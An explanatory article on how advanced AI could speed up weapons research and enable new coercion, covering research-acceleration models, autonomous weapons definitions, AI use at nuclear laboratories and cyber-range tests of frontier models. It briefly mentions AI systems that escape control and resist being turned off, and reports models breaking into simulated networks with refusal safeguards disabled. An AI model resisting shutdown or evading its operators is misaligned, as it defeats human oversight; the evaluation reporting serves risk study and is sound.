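# Military weapons development and new forms of coercion as risks of advanced AI

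## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change what people are able to do to one another by force. Researchers and policy analysts worry about this in two forms. In one, AI speeds up the invention of weapons, so that states go to war more readily or terrorists kill more people. In the other, a government or a company uses AI to control a population that it once needed soldiers, police and officials to control. Both worries rest on the same argument, which has four links:

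1. AI systems do scientific and engineering research.
2. That research yields new weapons and new tools for controlling people.
3. The weapons and tools change who can threaten whom.
4. The people who hold them use them.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. AI might do excellent theoretical research, but laboratories, test ranges and factories might still take years to turn a design into a weapon. Research might help defenders as much as attackers. A new weapon might not change the balance of power between two states, because the weaker one can still retaliate with nuclear weapons or copies the invention within a year. Those who have a new weapon may also choose not to use it, just as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

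The full argument requires all four links to hold, so its probability is the product of each link's probability, given the ones before it. For illustration, if each of these probabilities were 70 per cent, the probability of the full argument would be about 24 per cent. Refuting one link would weaken the argument but not rule out all the harm, because some of it does not require all four links. A ruler can tighten control with existing cameras and software, and a state can attack a rival out of fear of a weapon the rival has not yet built.

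### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work, including research. An AGI could, for example, read everything published on a class of alloys, plan the next experiments and interpret the results as well as a team of metallurgists. There is no agreed test for it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a programme at the American research organisation RAND, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". They expect increasingly advanced AI to transform militaries whether or not anyone crosses it. The four-link argument does not require AI to reach the threshold either. A system good at weapons research and poor at everything else would be enough for the first two links.

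Coercion means getting people or states to act against their will by force or the threat of harm. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separated brute force from threats. An army that storms a city and occupies it uses brute force, and only the defenders' strength matters to the result. An army that shells the city until the mayor surrenders uses the threat of more shells, and the result depends on what the mayor wants and fears. Threats work only if the victim knows what the other side demands, expects harm for refusing, and believes that giving in will prevent the harm, since someone who expects to be killed either way has no reason to obey.

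Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but getting him to walk to jail takes a hold that hurts until he does. Much of the worry about AI and repression is based on this limit. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to work, patrol, inform and carry out orders, and so have had to pay, persuade or frighten them. A ruler whose machines did that work would need less collaboration, and could do by brute force some of what used to take threats or bargains. Schelling also remarked that a threat of damage does nothing against a car with no driver. A crowd facing armed robots would have the same difficulty, since it could frighten or win over only the robots' owners.

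The International Labour Organization's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which that person did not volunteer. The European Labour Authority, an EU agency, explains that "penalty" covers a wide range of pressures, and that volunteering means giving free and informed consent to take the job and being free to leave at any time. A farm worker whose employer threatens to report her to the immigration police if she quits is in forced labour, even if she took the job gladly. The convention exempts military service, normal civic duties, emergency work, minor communal services, and convict labour that is publicly supervised and not hired out to private companies. The military exemption covers only purely military work, so it applies to a conscript digging trenches but not to one sent to pick cotton.

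An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, point to a possible first use in combat. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described attacks on retreating fighters in Libya by drones such as the Kargu-2, which could strike without a data link to an operator.

Governments have argued over how exactly to define autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) compares several definitions. One covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, while the chair of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) added that the weapon must also identify the target. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which members had reached provisional consensus, a weapon still counts as autonomous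 if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or if someone uses it only to destroy objects. An autonomous drone therefore remains in the category when an officer tells it to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries supported the agreed text, but states failed to open treaty negotiations in November, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

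The offence-defence balance is how hard and costly it is to attack compared with defending. Siege cannon, for example, shifted it towards attackers by making high castle walls easy to break. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a company whose next model could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as able as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He said such a model could seriously disrupt the balance in cyberspace, but did not say in which direction. It could help either side, because programmers can look for software flaws to exploit or to repair.

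### Where the argument came from

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) set out the four links before AI systems could do much research. It began with four ways AI could speed up science: by making scientists more productive, by freeing people from other jobs to become scientists, by generating the wealth to pay for more research, and by automating research itself. Automation seemed to Clarke and Whittlestone the most dramatic of these, because software is easy to copy and can work at all hours. In the extreme case, they foresaw very rapid progress, which other researchers call a technology explosion.

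Faster science, in their account, could make weapons and pathogens easier to produce and leave governments less time to regulate them. New capabilities could then destabilize relations between states, for instance by exposing previously safe nuclear launchers to attack. In their most extreme scenario, a small group gains unprecedented power and uses it "to control and subjugate the rest of the world" for a long time. This could happen suddenly, as when the Spanish conquistadors arrived in America with better technology, or gradually, as automation moves nearly all income to the AI's owners.

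Clarke and Whittlestone hedged a good deal. They thought AI might also help states cooperate, for example by improving the contracts rivals could use to commit to nuclear disarmament. They found it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons led directly to a global catastrophe. Their survey describes possibilities, and it is now old. Its example of an AI research assistant was Elicit, a tool built on the language model GPT-3 that helped with literature reviews.

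A year later, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers by cause into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape control. They discussed weapons both in the hands of terrorists and in the hands of competing militaries. They also explained how repression would work in more detail than the earlier survey. Totalitarian governments have needed millions of willing functionaries to watch and manage everyone else. If AI could collect the information, process it and act on it, an ever smaller group could do the job. Such a regime might also last longer, since many dictatorships have fallen when the dictator died, and an AI system that helped to run the state would not die. They wrote for a wide audience and relied on illustrative stories. They gave reasons to expect these outcomes but did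 not measure how likely they are.

By 2025 the argument had reached American defence planners. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a RAND paper on AGI and national security in February of that year, and Mitre took its contents to a Senate subcommittee in March. They list five problems:

1. A "wonder weapon" might suddenly give its first holder a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
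2. A systemic shift might alter the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, changing contests such as hiding against finding or precision against mass.
3. Nonexperts might learn to develop dangerous weapons, with AGI as a "malicious mentor".
4. Artificial entities might act on their own in the world, against the intentions of their makers, and resist attempts to turn them off.
5. Instability might grow as states and companies race for AGI and misjudge one another.

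All of these except the problem of artificial entities bear on weapons and coercion. A wonder weapon would give the advantage to whoever invents it, but Mitre also cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well has mattered more than discovering it first. If that holds for AI, the advantage goes to the state that reorganises its forces around it, which takes longer and gives rivals time to respond. Instability can arise even if no such weapon exists. Mitre told the senators that governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, because a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind may act first.

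Trying to solve one of the five problems can make another worse. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a later talk in which Mitre makes this point in general terms. An obvious case is a government that rushes to build a wonder weapon before its enemies do, and so intensifies the race it fears. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines that race in essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, and is part of a series that Mitre, Predd and Horowitz helped to edit.

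RAND's five problems concern threats to US national security, and none of them is a government using AI against its own citizens. The case for worrying about repression at home comes from the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

### Three dangers often run together

People who say that AI is dangerous may mean any of three things. Those in charge of a state, an army or a company could use AI to attack or subdue others. Small groups could use it to kill on a scale that only states could once manage. Or AI systems could act against the people who operate them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the misuse of AI by governments and companies "top-down" and its misuse by citizens "bottom-up", and treat rogue AI separately. Their example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, carried out without AI, killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800.

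The argument about weapons and coercion concerns misuse of AI, both by those in charge and by small groups. It assumes that AI does what its users want. Some cases are hard to classify. In 2023 an open-source project turned the language model GPT-4 into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably counted it as malicious use, since a person chose the goal. An automated border system that opens fire by mistake is harder to classify, because nobody meant it to attack, yet it could start a war between two governments that each fully controlled their other weapons.

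Distinguishing the dangers matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government could respond to the threat of terrorism with intense surveillance and by keeping powerful AI in the hands of a trusted minority. These measures would make an attack by a cult less likely, but would also make a dictatorship easier to establish. Similarly, an AI system that reliably follows orders is less likely to turn on its operators, but its obedience would also make it more useful to a tyrant than an army that might refuse to shoot.

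The dangers also rest on different forecasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert views into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first builder of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Some in this camp, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, want democracies to build it before autocracies do. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about the speed and power of the technology but expects humanity to lose control of it. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without producing any weapon that lets one country prevail over all the others.

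These camps reject different steps in the argument. People who expect loss of control doubt that the builders of the weapons will be the ones using them. People in the replacement camp accept that AI will do research but doubt that the results will overturn the military balance. Even if the military balance holds, a new weapon could still decide a regional war, or a government could use it to oppress its own people.

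### Frontier models in December 2026

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, already do part of the work in the first link. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, reported that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude settled that problem, a question in mathematics that had been open for decades. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its AI agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, found that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run,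 with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. Models do less well at everyday professional work. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees on any task. All of this work happens on computers, whereas most weapons also need materials, workshops and test ranges.

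## How AI could speed up weapons research

Weapons research uses the same physics, chemistry and computing as the rest of science, so AI that speeds up science could speed up weapons research too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI systems can do the thinking part of research about as well as people, a decade could bring as much new technology as an ordinary century. They call such a large and sustained acceleration of progress a technology explosion, and think one is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI.

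### How fast research effort could grow

The research effort of the world's scientists and engineers grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use 4 per cent in their calculations. They measure AI's research effort by the number of people working remotely who would be needed to contribute as much. Based on trends in early 2025, they estimated that it could grow about 25-fold a year.

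The figure is the product of two trends. Bigger training runs and better algorithms made training about ten times more effective each year, and a company could use a gain of that size to run ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same chips. Companies were also adding chips, which multiplied the computing power available for running models by about 2.5 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is disputable whether 25 times as many copies would do 25 times as much useful research. But companies can use the same gains to build more capable models instead of running more copies, and the two expect that to raise research effort even faster.

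Suppose AI supplies 1 per cent of the world's research effort, people supply the rest, and AI's contribution grows 25-fold each year. After one year, total effort would have risen by only about 28 per cent. After two, it would be more than seven times its starting level, and AI would supply most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that AI would probably match the total human research effort within two decades, and perhaps within a few years.

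They then consider the ten years after that point. In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing because there is no more electricity for them, but better algorithms and additional chips still raise AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive case, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems improve it further, and effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. They think there is a roughly even chance that such a feedback loop would speed up progress.

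### From effort to progress

Ten million times the effort does not produce ten million times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula from the economics of growth, called an idea production function:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ / A^β

S is total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a scaling constant. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

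The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the tendency of people researching at the same time to duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent β (beta) accounts for "fishing out", which means that researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work. With β at 2.4, each time the level of technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep the same rate of progress. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of progress stayed roughly the same.

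If research effort grows 4 per cent a year, the formula gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires ten times that rate, or 12.5 per cent a year. An immediate tenfold speed-up takes about 21.5 times the effort because of stepping on toes. Effort must then grow 40 per cent a year to hold that speed because of fishing out, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead, it has to double every year, for a total increase of about 1,000-fold.

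The conservative case far exceeds this. Ten million times the effort would raise the level of technology about 50-fold in ten years, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the present rate. This result rests on a long extrapolation, since Bloom and colleagues' data cover a twentyfold rise in the number of researchers, and nobody has observed a thousandfold or millionfold rise.

### Experiments and equipment

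The formula so far covers only thinking. A chemist with a thousand assistants and one furnace still has to wait for the furnace. Some experiments must be done in order because the result of one determines what the next should be. Experiments can also be slow in themselves, as in a drug trial, which takes as long as patients' bodies take to respond.

To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S with a blend of thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

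S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They take the 0.7 from US data in which labour makes up about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. If P does not grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and the yearly growth after it about 57 per cent instead of 40. That works out at a little over 7,000-fold for the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative case. (At this point their text gives that growth as ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth a year makes ten million, as in their own table.)

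This blend favours AI because it lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable formula, which they credit to Phil Trammell. It assumes that researchers gradually run out of tasks they can do in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 to about 20 per cent a year. That is more than a tenfold increase, but effort reaches this level only at the end of the decade. The average speed-up over the ten years would be about sevenfold, and the formula ignores "fishing out", the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this formula. How much AI speeds up science therefore depends mainly on how far thinking can replace experiments.

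They have reasons to think it can achieve a lot. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could plan each experiment to yield as much as possible, re-analyse old data, and use simulations in fields such as materials science and robotics. A shortage of equipment would also make it very profitable to build more. Because overall progress is an average across fields, a century's worth could come from mathematics, computing and computational biology even if particle physics did not advance.

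That last reply applies less to weapons. An air force that wants a better missile needs progress in the fields that missiles depend on, including the slow parts of the work as well as the fast ones. A century of progress in pure mathematics would help it little.

### Which stages of weapons work would speed up

Much of the early work on a weapon is thinking and simulation, such as reading published research, choosing materials, comparing designs and writing guidance software. AI could speed up all of this, as well as cyberattack and code-breaking, which consist almost entirely of such work. Testing is slower because a new aircraft, for example, has to fly in bad weather and against jamming, and when it crashes the engineers have to build another. AI can reduce the number of test flights by predicting most of the failures, but engineers still have to check the predictions against real flights.

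Some weapons cannot be tested realistically. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon considers a surprise attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once. The attacker could never rehearse it against the real target, and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random. Even if a very good simulation convinced the scientists who built it, a president might still be unwilling to risk the country on it.

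Testing is followed by production, training and the development of doctrine, an army's settled understanding of how to fight. Factories need tools and trained workers. Crews have to practise, and officers have to work out what the new weapon is for, usually through trial and error in exercises. More research effort does little to shorten these stages unless machines can also do the physical work.

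In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues illustrate how faster science could affect military planning by imagining that AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold by 2030. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which are meant to keep their missiles safe from attack by being impossible to find. In the imagined scenario, before the last of the twelve went on its first patrol, detection science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. Pruet and colleagues write that no existing institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade". However, their example concerns the state of the science, and a navy would still have to build the detectors, spread them across an ocean and learn to tell submarines from whales.

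### Less time to decide

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

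Faster weapons research would leave governments less time to respond, because people would still think, argue and sleep at their usual pace, and parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government that might once have had three years between a rival's decision to build a weapon and its completion would have less than four months to discover the project, judge how serious it was, consult its allies, and then negotiate or prepare a defence.

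The replay speeds up factories as well as ideas, which is a large assumption for the Manhattan Project. Most of the real project's money went to plants for making enriched uranium and plutonium, and extra physicists could not have built those plants in a tenth of the time.

### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast because robots and AI can build more robots and factories. Machines have multiplied output for two centuries, but people have always had to run them, so adding machines without adding workers soon added little output. If robots could do nearly all the work of mining, manufacturing and construction, the stock of machines could keep doubling without more workers.

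They give two rough estimates of how fast automated production could grow. In the first, if a set of automated factories takes two years to build another set of equal size, and the owners devote three-quarters of the capacity to building more factories, the total doubles about every two and a half years. The second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours as one person, so its work is worth about $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it pays for itself in less than six months. If owners spent all the profit on more robots, the number of robots would double at least twice a year.

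Both estimates leave out the early stage of growth, which is the hardest. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots to be about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, and they expected a fairly gradual start because people would have to build the first capable ones. The robot estimate also assumes that wages stay at $50,000 as the number of robots grows rapidly, and that there are enough motors, chips and minerals. Growth on this scale is therefore much less certain than faster progress in mathematics or software. If it happened, it would matter a great deal to armed forces, because a government could order the same factories to make drones, missiles or a larger nuclear arsenal.

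### Inventing a weapon and adopting it

An army can have a new weapon and still not know how to fight with it. Michael Horowitz has made this objection for years. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which changed war through hundreds of uses, and argues that its effect will depend on how organisations adopt it. *Engines of Power* studies the military consequences of electricity, which armies could make little use of until they had generators and engineers. It argues that technologies of this kind change armed forces broadly but late, and favour countries with a strong industry in the technology.

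Horowitz worried in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that American companies would lead the world in AI while bureaucracy and budget rules slowed the US government's adoption of it. China might get the technology later but use it sooner. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used autonomous drones as a test case, drawing on interviews with American and Ukrainian military experts. It found that AI plays a growing role in analyzing intelligence and advising commanders, but expected its spread into physical machines to be harder.

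West Point's Modern War Institute has published the claim that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks. That is conceivable for software that one team writes and another uses, but the evidence on adoption makes it very hard to believe for an aircraft, which needs pilots, mechanics, spare parts and a place in the war plan.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the same objection to society as a whole. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. Institutions do not always move quickly, even in emergencies. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that during the pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the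 company announced its trial results. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that where mistakes can kill, people start using a technology decades after it is invented.

Slow institutions could change. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, ask how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe. A government that fears defeat has more reason than a drug regulator to change its rules, and more power to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if even one country let factories be built without the usual permits, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and others would feel strong pressure to follow. Some weapons also require little reorganisation, especially those that a small team can operate from a computer.

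The adoption argument is stronger against a sudden monopoly than against new weapons as such. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects AI to give the first country to use it only a limited advantage in most areas, because so many companies and governments are developing it. Rivals would then soon have any weapon that one country invented, making it less likely that one power would dominate and more likely that many states would have the same dangerous weapon.

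### How much research AI does now

The best measurements of how much AI speeds up research come from AI companies and concern research on AI itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that the company's agents did about three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

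This does not mean that AI supplied three-quarters of the research, because an agent may spend a day watching a training run or repeating a failed attempt, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's measure counts only what an agent contributes. People at OpenAI still chose what to study and which results to pursue. The company also expected its overall progress to increase more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments.

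In the estimates that OpenAI published two months later, the agents' unaided success rate falls as tasks get longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight. The rate for the longer tasks had been only 13 per cent in March. Success varies even more by kind of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The agents are also expensive. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

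AI agents do worse on work without a clear right answer. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Epoch AI's November test of models on its own research tasks supports the same conclusion. Agents have become good at research tasks that someone else has defined and can check, and they are improving within months, but they do not yet replace the researcher who decides which tasks are worth doing.

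AI research is also relatively easy to automate, because most of its experiments run on computers. Evidence from other sciences is thinner. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down if good predictions from a wrong theory keep researchers from looking for a better one.

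### Frontier models at the weapons laboratories

The United States already uses frontier models at the laboratories that design and maintain its nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Scientists at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

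The NNSA (2025), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, said that by August the machine had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's models. Scientists would use it to study how plutonium ages and to guard against biological threats, the agency said. More generally, the agency was using AI to analyse measurements, plan experiments and run its facilities.

Los Alamos and Sandia have since taken on more AI research. In July, Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that they would lead 13 projects in a $5 billion government programme to speed up science with AI. The projects include work on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

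The NNSA's announcement mentions no new weapon and gives no measure of how much time the models save. But planning experiments and analysing the results are also a large part of designing a weapon. If a laboratory used the models to help design one on a classified network, the public would probably not hear of it for years.

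## Cyberattack and code-breaking

Cyberweapons are software that developers can test on simulated networks, so building them hardly requires the test ranges and factories that slow the development of other weapons. Code-breaking requires even fewer physical facilities because it is mostly mathematics. General-purpose AI models already have abilities in both fields that armed forces and intelligence services would want, although companies sell these models mainly for programming and office work.

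### The "splendid first cyber strike"

RAND's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberweapon. Mitre described to the US Senate an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's defences that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch any. In Mitre's version, the victim loses all ability to retaliate with cyberattacks.

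An attacker would need extraordinary reach to disable a rival's cyber forces. A nuclear planner can count missile silos on satellite photographs, but a cyber unit is harder to find because it needs only trained people, computers and an internet connection, so it can work from an office block, a private company or an allied country. It may keep some of its equipment offline, and it may have broken into the attacker's power grid years earlier and be waiting for orders.

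The attack would have to hit all these targets at nearly the same time, because the first failures would warn the defenders to disconnect whatever still worked. Even a high success rate against each target may not be enough. Suppose the enemy has 50 separate cyber units, and the attack has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each unit, the chance of disabling all 50 is only about 60 per cent. Real targets are not independent, which could help either side. If every unit runs the same software, one flaw could let the attacker disable them all, but fixing that flaw could also protect them all.

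The units would also have to stay disabled, but technicians can often restore a computer from a backup within days, unlike a bombed silo. A country that could not retaliate with cyberattacks could still retaliate with missiles, unless the attack also disabled its military command systems, including nuclear command.

### How well AI can break into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and work through without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small company network with weak defences. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of the model succeeded in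 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6. The later version was also the first model to complete a range that imitates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presents this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

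AISI deliberately left a way into The Last Ones, but not into its next major test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI expected the test to stay difficult for some time.

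Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought more time or different instructions might have helped. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

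The models had several advantages a real attacker would lack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this one test required.

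The absence of defenders matters most for military use. Spies need to stay hidden for months, and an attacker who wants to shut down an air defence system has to keep control of it until the aircraft arrive. Zero Energy measured neither ability. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should now include active human defenders, since models are close to mastering networks without them.

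Results on real products are more mixed. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with tasks graded by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any tasks in the hardest category, "Elite".

### The restricted release of Mythos

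When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to selected organisations, citing a large improvement in hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar.

Companies have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, so outside checks of their claims are valuable. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws was less clear. The confirmed improvement is more useful to attackers, who must both find and exploit flaws, than to defenders, who mostly need to find flaws because they can fix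 them without knowing how to exploit them.

The restriction did not last long. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

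Safeguards of this kind protect the public only while attackers have no comparable model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. It cautions that the newer figures do not show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps as quickly. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

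### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography makes messages unreadable to anyone without a secret key. It also provides digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers gain confidence in a method when years of attempts to break it have failed.

AI models began helping to find weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results its researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result threatened any system in use. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's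 new results* (2026) pointed out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check, because experts had to make sure that any formal proof proved the right statement.

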